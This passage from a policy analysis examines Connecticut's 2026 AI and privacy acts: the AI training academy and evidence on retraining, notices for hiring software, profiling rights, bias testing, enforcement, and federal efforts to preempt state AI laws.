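It is less clear how the state will pay for this. The April fiscal note lists no cost for the academy. An estimate that the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) published for an earlier amendment included about $150,000 a year for the state colleges, apparently for the same purpose. That would be a small budget for teaching everyone from 13-year-olds to business owners. SB 5 also doesn't require the courses to be free, so the college could start charging if money ran short.

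WSHU's *CT AI Academy to expand following high demand* (2025) reported high enrollment in the program's first months. Enrollment figures don't measure how many people finish the course or whether it helps them find work, and SB 5 doesn't require the academy to publish figures on either.

From January 1, 2027, the Labor Department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the academy. The Office of Fiscal Analysis expects the necessary change to the claims website to cost $1,000. The secretary of the state must tell small businesses about the courses through the office's usual channels, and the housing department must work with housing authorities to reach residents. Visiting programs for parents of young children will also provide information. Since October 1, 2026, the state treasurer has been required to try to reach the parents of children in the "baby bonds" program, which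 invests money for children born into low-income families.

By July 1, 2027, a state committee on technology talent must work with colleges and other training providers to develop AI programs on subjects such as prompt writing and AI for small-business operations. SB 5 also deleted the committee's earlier duty to plan for at least doubling the number of software developers and similar workers in Connecticut by January 2026.

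### Does retraining work?

Experiments suggest that short, general training does little by itself, while long programs tied to particular jobs can help a lot. In a federal trial, Fortson and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned about 35,000 job seekers to basic services, individual help from staff, or individual help plus access to training funds. Individual help raised earnings, but adding access to training funds had not raised them further after 30 months. Many people without that access found training elsewhere, which makes the comparison less informative.

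Year Up, a program for young adults with low incomes, had much better results. It is far more intensive than Charter Oak's 15-hour course, with six months of full-time classes and a six-month internship, often in technology or finance. Fein and Dastrup (2022) followed about 2,500 applicants whom researchers had randomly admitted or turned away. Those admitted earned roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year more than those turned away in the later years of the study. But the program cost about $28,000 per person, and employers paid more than half of that.

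Hyman and colleagues (2025) studied workers in occupations exposed to AI, using records of 1.6 million periods of government-funded training from 2012 to 2023. They compared trainees with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of exposed workers, but they gained 25 percent less from it than workers with little exposure to AI. Among the exposed workers, those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. The study wasn't a randomized experiment, and a short course in using AI differs from training for a new occupation. Still, the results suggest that AI may not be the best subject for a claims processor to study after losing her job to software.

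The academy's badge might help a little. Athey and Palikot (2024) ran an experiment with more than 800,000 people who had completed online courses, mostly in developing countries. They encouraged a random group to share their certificates on LinkedIn and made sharing easier. A year later, people in that group were 6 percent more likely to report a new job. Because everyone in the experiment had completed a course, the result shows the value of displaying a certificate but doesn't measure the value of the course itself.

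The academy may still be worth its cost, because a cheap course needs to help only a few people. But it is a poor substitute for longer training for someone who has lost a career. Connecticut could better measure the academy's effect by sending a reminder about it to a random half of unemployment claimants in 2027 and comparing the two groups' later earnings. The Labor Department could do this and still give everyone the notice the act requires.

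### Schools, teachers and college students

Since July 1, 2026, Connecticut's public schools have had to cover "artificial intelligence and emerging technologies" in their required computer science instruction. The act doesn't set a grade level or number of hours or require a separate course, so a district could probably comply with a few lessons.

The rule for future teachers, which took effect on the same day, is weaker. Teacher preparation programs must cover computer science, but that instruction only "may include" the responsible use of emerging technologies. A new teacher could therefore have to teach children about AI without having studied it. The academy's courses for teachers could help fill this gap.

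SB 5 renamed a state account for computer science education and let the state also use it for workforce development. The account can pay for teacher training and new lessons, but it currently has no funding, according to the fiscal note.

The act created a talent-matching program for college students, also effective July 1, 2026. The state's Office of Higher Education must work with an alliance of most of Connecticut's colleges to match students with company-led AI projects, including projects for state and local government. The alliance is also to hold a yearly research symposium, quarterly meetings on the skills employers need, and a yearly public competition to solve state agencies' problems with AI. SB 5 requires the office to do this "within existing appropriations", but the office is expected to need $150,000 a year for a contractor, according to the fiscal note. The program has no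 deadline for matching the first students.

Internships and real projects are closer to what worked at Year Up than online lessons are. They could also help if companies are hiring fewer beginners, because students would graduate with some experience. Whether they help depends on how many companies offer projects and whether those companies later hire the students.

### What business and labor want

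Connecticut business leaders hope AI will greatly raise productivity, but workers are worried about the technology (Lockhart (2026), in *CT redoubles efforts to equip workforce for AI economy*). State officials have mostly responded with training. In October they promoted the Tech Talent Accelerator, a program that brings colleges and businesses together, and said Connecticut was uniquely prepared to help workers through the disruption (Lockhart (2026), in *CT leaders tout efforts to train workforce in AI*).

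Training is easy for employers to support because it doesn't restrict what they do. The California Federation of Labor Unions has asked for more. It sponsored California's layoff disclosure law, and its president, Lorena Gonzalez, also wants rules that keep workplace AI under human control and limit surveillance. Goldfarb, the employment lawyer, would require a human to make the final decision on any dismissal and record the reason, but would give employers credit for independent bias audits.

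In Connecticut, some of this argument will continue in a working group that SB 5 created to propose further AI laws. Six of its 16 voting seats go to representatives of industries that make or use AI, or of their trade associations. Small businesses and labor organizations have two seats each. The group must recommend ways to protect state employees from harm when agencies adopt AI, and plan training for people without high-speed internet. It must report by February 1, 2027, a month after the university's study is due.

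## How the privacy rules and the AI act work together

SB 4 and SB 5 are separate acts, but both depend on the CTDPA's definitions in section 42-515 of Connecticut's statutes. SB 4 rewrote part of that section. SB 5 uses that section's definition of personal data to determine which hiring software needs a notice, so a change to the privacy law can change the reach of the AI act.

### One definition in two acts

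SB 5's employment rules apply to software that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking or other output that plays a substantial part in an employment decision. SB 5 gives personal data "the same meaning as provided in section 42-515". That definition excludes publicly available information, so software that used nothing else would fall outside the rules. SB 4 narrowed what counts as publicly available, which apparently widened the range of software that SB 5 covers.

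This interpretation comes from reading the two acts together, and a court could reject it. Courts sometimes read a borrowed definition as it stood on the day the legislature borrowed it. But Lamont signed both acts on the same day, and both definitions took effect on October 1, 2026, so SB 5's employment rules were never in force with the old definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains the scope of these rules through a different test, whether the software is a "substantial factor" in the decision.

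The practical effect is probably small. Most résumé software processes personal data however the law is read, because a résumé sent to one employer isn't public. The change matters more for tools that search the web. Suppose a company sells reports that score applicants on their court records, news coverage and old posts. Before SB 4, it could have argued that everything it used was public. Now, if it combines those records with an applicant's email address or work history, the result is personal data. Posts that the applicant restricted to friends are also personal data.

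The "substantial factor" test will probably cause more disputes. It requires that the software meaningfully alter the outcome of the decision. If the software ranks 400 résumés and a manager reads only the top 40, it has clearly altered the outcome for the other 360. If the manager reads all 400 with a score beside each name, the employer could say the scores changed nothing, and an applicant would find that hard to disprove.

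### Rights over automated decisions

The CTDPA's right to opt out of profiling covers automated decisions about loans, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, jobs and health care. Until July 2026 the right applied only when software alone made the decision, so a company could avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Since then it has applied to any automated decision on these subjects, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025).

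A consumer can question a result, ask whether a company profiles her for such decisions and, where feasible, review the data. In housing, she can correct wrong data and have the company decide again. For example, a tenant could get a new decision if a landlord's software rejected her because of someone else's eviction. A borrower in the same position could correct the record but couldn't insist on a new decision.

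These rights are narrower than they appear from the list of subjects, because most of the decisions on the list come from organizations that the CTDPA largely exempts, such as insurers, hospitals and colleges. The rights probably matter most against landlords and some lenders.

A company that profiles consumers for these decisions must also write an *impact assessment*. It must describe:

- the purpose and benefits of the profiling
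- any foreseeable risk of harm, and what the company has done about it
- the main kinds of data that go in and the results that come out
- how the company measures performance, and any known limitations
- how it monitors the system once in use

The assessment requirement applies to processing that began on or after August 1, 2026. A landlord that has used the same scoring software since 2024 may not have to assess it, though each new tenant's score is arguably new processing. The Attorney General can demand an assessment, but the public can't see it.

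SB 5 is simpler. From October 1, 2027, an employer must give an applicant or employee a written notice before it makes the decision. The notice must give the software's trade name and purpose, the kinds of personal data it will analyze, where the data came from and how the software will assess them. If the software deals with the applicant directly, as in an automated interview, the employer must disclose that too, unless it is obvious. An employer may withhold trade secrets but must tell the applicant it is doing so.

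The notice, which the Future of Privacy Forum calls "a heads-up", doesn't give anyone a right to refuse, see a score, learn the reason for a rejection or ask a human to reconsider. SB 5 also doesn't require a bias audit or risk assessment.

#### Who falls between the two laws

Job applicants probably get only SB 5's notice, not the CTDPA's rights as well. The CTDPA's definition of a consumer leaves out people acting in an employment context, and the original 2022 act also exempts data about applicants and workers that a company collects and uses in the context of that role. However, the CTDPA's list of important decisions includes "any employment opportunity", which suggests that its rights were meant to cover at least some people looking for work.

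| Who is affected | Rights under the CTDPA | Rights under SB 5 from October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant whom a landlord's software rejects | Opt out, learn the reason, correct the data and get a new decision | None |
| A borrower whom a covered lender's software rejects | Opt out and learn the reason | None |
| A job applicant whom software ranks low | Probably none | Written notice before the decision |
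| An employee whom software selects for dismissal | Probably none | Written notice before the decision |
| An employee whose shifts software sets | Probably none | None |
| A self-employed driver whose account software closes | Probably none | Probably none, because the notice is for employees and applicants |

Unlike the CTDPA, SB 5's employment rules have no minimum business size and no exemption for nonprofits. A nonprofit hospital that ranks nurses' applications must therefore send the notices even though the CTDPA doesn't apply to it.

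### Testing for bias

Neither law requires companies to test their software for bias, but both make such tests useful in a discrimination case. A basic test compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it shortlists 60 percent of male applicants and 36 percent of female applicants, the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination.

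Under SB 5, the human rights commission or a court may weigh how thorough and recent an employer's tests were. The CTDPA has a similar rule for discrimination against consumers, but it also makes a lack of testing relevant. SB 5 mentions only evidence of testing, so an employer that never tested could argue that the lack of testing shouldn't count against it.

This gives employers a mixed incentive to test. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.6 and keeps using the software has created evidence against itself that it could have avoided by not testing. But an employer can't escape a complaint by blaming the software, so good tests may be among its best evidence. The rule against blaming the software applies to complaints against employers but not employment agencies, though an agency would probably struggle to make that defense anyway.

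Testing for racial bias often requires data on people's race, which is sensitive. Since July 2026 the CTDPA has let companies use such data internally to find and correct bias in profiling if there is no other effective way. They must not share the data with third parties and must delete it afterwards. An outside auditor would probably have to work as a processor under the company's instructions, which might make the audit less independent.

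### Personal data in AI training

Since July 1, 2026, companies subject to the CTDPA have had to disclose in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models, the kind of AI behind most chatbots. A one-word answer is apparently enough. Companies don't have to name the model or specify the data, and the disclosure rule doesn't give consumers a right to refuse this use of their data.

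The CTDPA's limits on new purposes may protect people more. An email company that collected messages to deliver them would probably need its users' consent to train a chatbot on them, because the training isn't necessary for delivering private messages and hardly seems compatible with it. If the company makes a material change to its privacy practices that affects data it already holds, it must also notify the people affected and give them a reasonable chance to withdraw consent.

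A developer that trains a model only on public web pages has nothing to disclose under this rule, because those pages count as public information, not personal data. If it also uses posts that people restricted to their friends, it probably has something to disclose.

A harder case is a company that makes résumé software and might train its own language model on the applications it receives. The company could claim the CTDPA's exemption for applicants' data, but the state seems to have the better argument that the exemption doesn't apply, because it covers data used for the application itself, and improving a product for other employers is a different use. If the exemption did apply, SB 5 wouldn't fill the gap, because its notice covers the data the software analyzes to reach a decision, not the data used to train it.

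### The state's own AI

The CTDPA doesn't apply to state agencies, so a resident can't use it to question an agency's automated decision about her benefits. Sections 37 and 38 of SB 5 regulate agencies in other ways.

Section 37 expands an existing public inventory of the AI systems that agencies use. By December 31, 2026, and each year after, the Department of Administrative Services must list each system's capabilities and whether it helps make decisions. The inventory must now also include the date of each system's last impact assessment, any access it has to residents' identifying information, and its known risks to residents and state employees. Since February 2024, the department has had to check these systems for unlawful discrimination, a check that neither act requires of private employers.

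Section 38, which took effect on October 1, 2026, bars state agencies from using AI to deliver public assistance, or in ways that materially affect people's rights or safety, unless they follow state policies. An agency that buys an AI system must post an impact assessment on its website at least 60 days before it starts using the system. The section does not require private landlords to post assessments of the software they use.

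The duty to publish an assessment applies when an agency buys or otherwise acquires AI, so it might not cover a system built by the agency's own staff. Section 38 also excludes any "data analytics tool", and an agency could try to use that label for software that flags benefit claims as suspicious. The exclusion seems to cover only tools in which AI is "incidental and not determinative", but the punctuation makes that reading debatable. Neither section gives an individual the right to an explanation or appeal.

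SB 5 also encourages AI developers to use the state's data. Section 36 requires the state's Chief Data Officer to look for agency data that would be useful for AI and publish it by January 1, 2028, after removing whatever privacy law requires. This removal needs care because the CTDPA generally treats information from government records as public. If a company later linked the data to named people by adding personal data from other sources, SB 4's rule on combined information should protect the result.

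### One supermarket chain under both acts

Four acts and the 2025 amendments to the CTDPA would apply to a supermarket chain that uses facial recognition, personalized offers and résumé-ranking software and later lays off staff.

| What the chain does | Its main duty | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches shoppers' faces against its list of suspected thieves | Post signs and use only its own database | House Bill 5222, sec. 45, which replaced SB 4, sec. 16 | Since October 1, 2026 |
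| Trains a chatbot on customers' messages | Disclose the training in its privacy notice | CTDPA, as amended in 2025 | Since July 1, 2026 |
| Uses loyalty card data to set personal offers | Give only permitted discounts and never raise a price this way | House Bill 5563, sec. 11, which replaced SB 4, sec. 11 | From July 1, 2027 |
| Ranks job applicants with software | Give written notice before each decision | SB 5, sec. 10 | From October 1, 2027 |
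| Answers a discrimination complaint | Not use the software as a defense | SB 5, secs. 13–14 | Since October 1, 2026 |
| Files a federal notice of mass layoffs | Disclose whether the layoffs relate to AI or other technology | SB 5, sec. 26 | Since October 1, 2026 |

In November 2027 Ellen Novak, a longtime customer of the chain, applies for a part-time cashier job there. As a customer, she can ask for her loyalty card profile, including anything the chain has inferred about her. When she applies, she gets a notice that software will rank her résumé, but the chain doesn't have to tell her the rank or the reason for it, even if she is ranked 212th out of 300 and the manager interviews 20 people. If she suspects that the software marks down older applicants, she can file an age discrimination complaint, and the chain can't defend itself by saying that the software made the choice.

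Suppose the chain also gives the software her shopping history. SB 5 requires the notice to list this source. The CTDPA's exemption for applicants' data probably doesn't apply, because the chain collected the history when she was a customer. Using it to judge her as a future employee is a new purpose that she could hardly have expected, so the chain would almost certainly need her consent.

The chain might also check applicants' photographs against its list of suspected thieves. From October 2027 the notice would have to disclose this if a match could determine who gets hired, but Novak would still have no clear way to find out whether she was on the list. If a false match got her banned from shopping at the store, she couldn't use the CTDPA's right to question an automated decision either, because the 2025 amendments removed access to "essential goods or services" from the list of important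 decisions.

The following year the chain installs more self-checkout machines and uses software to choose which cashiers to dismiss. It must notify each cashier before making the decision. If the software ranks cashiers by how fast they scan groceries, the chain might invoke SB 5's exemption for decisions about "productivity monitoring". The better reading is that this exemption covers how an employer monitors its staff, not whom it dismisses as a result.

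The layoff disclosure is a separate duty that covers why the chain cut the jobs, while the notice to cashiers covers how it chose whom to lay off. If the layoffs are large enough to require a federal notice, the chain has to answer yes because of the self-checkout machines, even if a manager picked every name by hand.

### Would one general AI law work better?

Colorado tried to cover most important automated decisions with a single law. Its AI Act of 2024 applied to "high-risk" AI in many industries, but it never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the replacement to concerns about overregulation, which led the state to set up a bipartisan committee that recommended the changes. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination,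 according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) is still much broader than SB 5, covering education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Like SB 5, it takes its definition of personal data from the state's privacy law. But it also borrows that law's definition of a consumer and adds employees and job applicants, which closes the gap Connecticut left.

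| For a rejected job applicant | Connecticut (SB 5) | Colorado (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | October 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Notice before the decision | A detailed written notice to each person | A short notice, which can be a public posting |
| Explanation afterwards | None | Within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong data | None | Yes, but not of scores or opinions |
| Review by a human | None | Where commercially reasonable |
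| Bias audit | Not required | Not required |

Connecticut tells applicants more than Colorado does before a decision, but less after it. Colorado's approach is probably more useful to someone the software misjudged, because she can't correct a mistake she doesn't know about. Colorado also does more to hold each company responsible for its own conduct. It voids contract terms that indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of the software (Holland & Knight, 2026). Connecticut's SB 5 has no such rule, and it lets an employer transfer its notice duties to the software maker by contract.

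A general law has the advantage of treating similar problems alike. One person can lose an apartment and another a job because of a wrong score, and both need to know why. Colorado gives them largely the same rights, but in Connecticut the tenant can get a new decision while the job applicant gets only a notice. A general law can also cover a new use of AI without a new bill.

But general wording leaves much for regulators to settle. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect, and published a revised draft only on October 6. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that parts of the draft went beyond the statute, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. Connecticut's statute lists what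 an employer's notice must contain, and employers have until October 2027 to prepare it.

Consumer advocates aren't satisfied with Colorado's law either. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such software. In October, EPIC and two other groups asked the state for stronger rules.

Narrower rules also have a political advantage. Maroney's broader bill of 2025 failed after a veto threat, and Colorado's first law gave no one an enforceable right during its two years as law. SB 5 passed easily, perhaps because a legislator who disliked one part could still support the rest. Colorado's law is also less general than it sounds, because it excludes advertising and content moderation, and the state needed a separate act for chatbots.

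Separate rules make sense for problems that have little in common. For example, a suicide protocol is vital for a companion chatbot but irrelevant to résumé software. Connecticut's use of separate rules works worst for automated decisions about people, because the main risks are much the same whether the decision is about a loan or a job.

California handles these decisions through its privacy law, under rules that also start on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that businesses must generally let people opt out of automated decisions, including hiring decisions, or appeal to a human who can overturn them. The rules apply only to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, and only when software substantially replaces human judgment.

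Connecticut could do something similar without passing a general AI law, by extending the CTDPA's profiling rights to job applicants and employees. An early draft of SB 4 would have narrowed the privacy law's exemption for some employment decisions. The working group on AI legislation must review other states' laws before it reports in February 2027, and extending the profiling rights would be a sensible change for it to recommend.

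## Who enforces the laws, and the federal challenge to state AI rules

If the supermarket chain never tells Ellen Novak that software will rank her résumé, she can't sue over the missing notice, but she can complain to the Attorney General, who decides whether to act. Most of the new rules work this way, but other agencies handle data brokers, discrimination complaints and layoff disclosures.

### Enforcers and penalties

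| Rules | Who enforces them | Main penalty | Can individuals sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTDPA, including facial recognition, deletion and location data | Attorney General | Up to $5,000 per willful violation | No |
| Genetic tests and personalized prices | Attorney General | Up to $5,000 per willful violation | No, except perhaps over the property right in genetic samples |
| AI subscriptions, companion chatbots, employment notices and provenance data | Attorney General | Up to $5,000 per willful violation | No |
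| Whistleblowers at frontier developers | Attorney General | Up to $1,000 per violation | Sometimes, under an older law |
| Data brokers | Department of Consumer Protection | Up to $200 a day for each violation in the original SB 4, which Public Act 26-100 changed to $200 a day per consumer | SB 4 doesn't provide for it |
| Discrimination involving hiring software | Human rights commission and courts | Back pay and other compensation | Yes, after a complaint to the commission |
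| Disclosure of AI-related layoffs | Labor Department | None specified | SB 5 doesn't provide for it |
| Social media rules for minors | Attorney General | Up to $5,000 per willful violation | Probably |

When the Attorney General enforces a rule through CUTPA, he can ask a court to stop the violation and make the company repay its customers. The $5,000 penalty is for willful violations, which include those the company should have known about. SB 5 doesn't specify how to count violations. An employer that sent no notices to 400 applicants might owe up to $5,000 if that counts as one violation, or up to $2 million if each missing notice counts separately.

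The $1,000 penalty for punishing whistleblowers is negligible for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A court order could matter more, because under section 2 it stays in force while the company appeals. An older state law lets some whistleblowers sue to get their jobs back and recover lost pay, but it mainly protects people who report violations to a public body, so an engineer who raised a danger only with her managers might be unable to sue.

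Individuals have their clearest remedy in discrimination cases. If Novak thinks the software gave her a lower score because of her age, she has 300 days to complain to the human rights commission, and she can later take the case to court. But she would have to prove discrimination without a right to see her score.

#### The 60-day chance to fix employment violations

The Attorney General may, but doesn't have to, give an employer or software maker 60 days to correct a violation of the employment-software rules before suing. This applies only to violations that occur by December 31, 2027. Since the notices don't start until October 1, 2027, the grace period covers just three months of violations.

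It is also unclear how an employer could cure a missing notice. The notice must come before the decision, so sending it to an applicant after rejecting her doesn't meet the requirement. The employer might have to reopen the decision. The Attorney General first has to determine that a cure is possible, and could reasonably find that it isn't if someone else already has the job.

### Can parents sue a social media company?

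Most of SB 5's consumer rules protect companies from private lawsuits in two ways. Only the Attorney General can enforce them, and the part of CUTPA that lets individuals sue does not apply. Section 39, on social media, contains neither protection. The text published by the Connecticut General Assembly makes a violation an unfair or deceptive trade practice.

Law firms disagree about whether users can sue. Davis Polk concludes that all of CUTPA's remedies are available, so users could sue for their losses and a court could also award punitive damages and legal fees. Sidley's *Trending Issues in State AI Regulation* (2026) says that SB 5 does not provide for private lawsuits, and makes no exception for section 39. Morrison Foerster's summary names the Attorney General as the sole enforcer of the chatbot, employment and provenance rules, but describes social media violations only as unfair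 or deceptive practices.

Davis Polk has the better argument, because courts usually assume that a legislature acted deliberately when it put an exclusion in several sections of an act and left it out of another. Sidley's statement is literally true, since the right to sue would come from CUTPA and not from SB 5, but a platform that relied on it could still face costly lawsuits.

The omission could still be a drafting accident. Legislators assembled SB 5 from several bills, and its drafting is inconsistent elsewhere too. Section 6, on chatbots and minors, lets only the Attorney General enforce it but, unlike section 5, doesn't expressly bar private lawsuits under CUTPA. A court would probably find the word "solely" in section 6 clear enough to bar them, but section 39 lacks even that word.

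Winning such a lawsuit would be difficult. CUTPA requires an "ascertainable loss of money or property", and a 15-year-old who watched two hours of recommended videos on a free app hasn't obviously lost either. A user would have a much simpler case if a platform charged her more because it couldn't personalize her feed. Section 39 generally prohibits that, and the overcharge is easy to measure.

Parents who paid for a child's therapy might rely on *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019), in which the Connecticut Supreme Court let families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sue a gun maker under CUTPA. The court accepted that physical injuries caused by wrongful advertising could support a claim. The decision concerned advertising, so it might not extend to an app's design. The parents would also have to prove that the violation caused their child's illness, and platforms would invoke Section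 230, the 1996 federal law that largely shields websites from liability for users' posts.

Even so, the possibility of class actions gives platforms a strong reason to comply, because one lawsuit could cover thousands of teenagers. The legislature has until January 2028 to decide whether it wants such lawsuits.

### The Attorney General's record

The Connecticut Attorney General was the first in the country to create a standalone privacy section. The section enforces the CTDPA and advises on other state and federal privacy laws, including the state's data breach law. The office doesn't appear to publish the section's staff numbers, so the section's workload is the best guide to its capacity.

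Data breaches alone must take up a good deal of the office's time. According to Inside Privacy, it received 1,830 breach notices in 2025, about seven per working day, and sent 63 warning letters to companies that seemed to have reported too late.

Complaints under the CTDPA are much rarer. IAPP's *State of the states* (2026) counted 70 since the office's previous enforcement report, or about one for every 50,000 residents. The law might exempt nearly one-third of them, which would leave about 50.

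The low number probably doesn't mean companies are obeying the law. People complain about what they can see, such as a home address on a website, but a shopper can't tell whether software used her data to raise a price. For many of the new rules, the Attorney General will have to look for violations without waiting for complaints.

#### Cases and settlements

Until the end of 2024, the CTDPA required the Attorney General's office to give companies 60 days to fix any violation that could be fixed, and the office sent more than a dozen violation notices in the law's first months (Connecticut Attorney General). It may still offer time to fix a violation, but no longer has to.

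One of those early notices led to what was apparently the first CTDPA settlement with a payment. TicketNetwork, an online ticket marketplace, received a notice on November 9, 2023, about deficiencies in its privacy policy. The settlement came 20 months later, in July 2025. The company agreed to pay $85,000 and report on how it handles consumers' requests, according to *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025). The same month, California announced a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline under its own privacy law.

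In November 2025 Connecticut also joined California and New York in a $5.1 million settlement with Illuminate Education, a school software company, over a data breach; its share was $150,000. The case relied on laws other than the CTDPA, but joint investigations are a sensible way for a small state to take on large companies. Connecticut belongs to a group of state privacy regulators, formed in 2025, that shares expertise and coordinates investigations.

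In August 2026 the office announced settlements with Meta and the tax software company TaxAct. The office had accused TaxAct of giving Meta and Google details of customers' finances, such as approximate income, tax refunds and number of dependents (Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026)).

Cases about minors have moved slowly. Bloomberg Law's *Minors' Data Protection Drives Connecticut Privacy Enforcement* (2026) reported only two violation notices between October 2024, when the CTDPA's first rules on minors took effect, and early 2026. Tong explained that most of the issues were too complex for a quick fix, so his office had relied more on requests for information. The office was also investigating messaging apps, gaming sites and chatbots.

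By early December 2026, the Attorney General didn't appear to have announced any case under the rules that took effect on October 1. Two months is too short a period to conclude much from that, given how long the TicketNetwork case took.

This record suggests that the new laws add work faster than the office can absorb it. The office must now watch shops' face databases, genetic testing companies and AI subscriptions, and chatbots will be added in January 2027. It will probably have to choose a few large cases and hope that they deter everyone else. SB 5 may eventually help, because its working group must develop proposals for a special technology court to hear disputes about AI and data privacy.

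### Washington's attempt to override state AI laws

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which lawyers call *preemption*. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so through a binding rule if Congress has given it that power. A president can't do it by executive order alone.

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the US attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous" also lose access to part of a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The program allocated about $144 million to Connecticut, but only the part not needed to build networks is at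 risk under the order.

The order also called for a national AI law that would preempt conflicting state laws. That proposal was supposed to spare state rules on child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, though people often describe them as exceptions to the whole order. The exceptions don't stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

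#### The court cases so far

The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both challenged Colorado's original AI Act in court. The state replaced the law in May 2026 before any judge ruled. In August the department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of real people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). This suggests the administration is willing to oppose state AI laws even when they address abuse.

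The Justice Department doesn't appear to have sued Connecticut. If it did, it would have to rely mainly on the Constitution, because Congress has passed no general AI law for SB 5 to conflict with. An argument that SB 5 burdens trade between states would be hard to win, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farms elsewhere. Free speech objections, like those already raised against other states' laws on social media feeds and warnings, look more promising.

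#### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Under the statement, federal law would implicitly preempt a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, noted that Colorado had already repealed the rules the proposal singled out.

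EPIC told the commission that it has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's argument is strong, at least against a policy statement, which doesn't bind courts the way a formal rule can. The preemption theory also fits Connecticut poorly. Colorado's original law required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which might lead them to change what their software produces. Connecticut's SB 5 instead requires employers to disclose their software and leaves the results to the state's ordinary discrimination law.

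### What the two sides want

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. Its main argument is that companies can't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. The argument has some merit, since a chatbot company must already track different reminder schedules in different states. But Connecticut copied much of SB 5 from California and New York, so complying with it adds less work than an entirely separate set of rules would.

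Connecticut Attorney General Tong takes the opposite view. In the September release, he called Washington "unable and unwilling" to do this work and said it would "fall to states like Connecticut".

Governor Lamont's position is less clear. His veto threat in 2025 and his support for SB 5 suggest that he accepts narrow state regulation, and he might well accept a national standard that kept the rules on minors.

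The Connecticut Business and Industry Association opposed several of the legislature's 2026 privacy and cybersecurity bills, including limits on data brokers and location data, objecting to the cost of new duties for employers. A single national standard would address part of that objection only if it replaced state rules instead of adding to them.

### Congress after the midterms

Congress has so far refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill.

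Later proposals are narrower. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have required large developers to address catastrophic risks and barred states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would exempt laws that apply to everyone, rules for companies and people that use AI, protections for minors, and state purchasing.

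On November 19 Trahan proposed a further change called *floor preemption*, under which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less. This would suit Connecticut, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Comparing a federal audit requirement with a state reporting channel, for example, is not straightforward.

Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, which makes a broad override of state laws unlikely. They can't easily pass a strong federal law either, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a Trump veto would take a two-thirds majority in both houses. Connecticut's rules will most likely stay in force for at least the next year while Congress negotiates.

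### Which Connecticut rules are most exposed

| Connecticut rule | Risk of preemption | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and whistleblower rules at frontier developers | Highest | The rules apply directly to AI developers |
| Provenance data in generated images, audio and video | Fairly high | The duty falls on developers, though it isn't clearly in the FRONTIER Act's three areas |
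| Companion chatbot rules for adults | Moderate | The rules single out AI and aren't limited to children |
| Employment notices | Fairly low | Most duties fall on employers that use AI |
| Chatbot and social media rules for minors | Fairly low | Federal proposals on AI generally spare child safety |
| State agencies' use of AI | Low | Federal proposals generally spare it |
| Data brokers, location data and genetic tests | Low | The rules apply whether or not a company uses AI |

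Even the frontier rules might survive the FRONTIER Act. The ban on retaliation resembles ordinary employment law, and a court might not treat an internal reporting channel as incident reporting. Connecticut's rules could also survive if "new" refers to obligations that states adopt after the federal law passes.

SB 5 also orders the Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot program, starting in July 2027, in which up to five independent organizations check AI models against safety standards. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules on outside audits, among other areas. But the pilot appears to be voluntary for developers, so it probably imposes no obligation that the act could preempt.

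The one weak point in the employment rules is Section 8, which requires software developers to give employers the information they need for their notices. If a court treated this requirement as a risk-transparency duty on developers, employers would still have to send notices but might struggle to find out how the software works.

Child safety rules face a separate threat from federal bills about children. A House version of the Kids Online Safety Act from December 2025 would have overridden many state laws on the same subject. Section 39 avoids imposing liability that conflicts with the federal children's privacy law, which covers children under 13.

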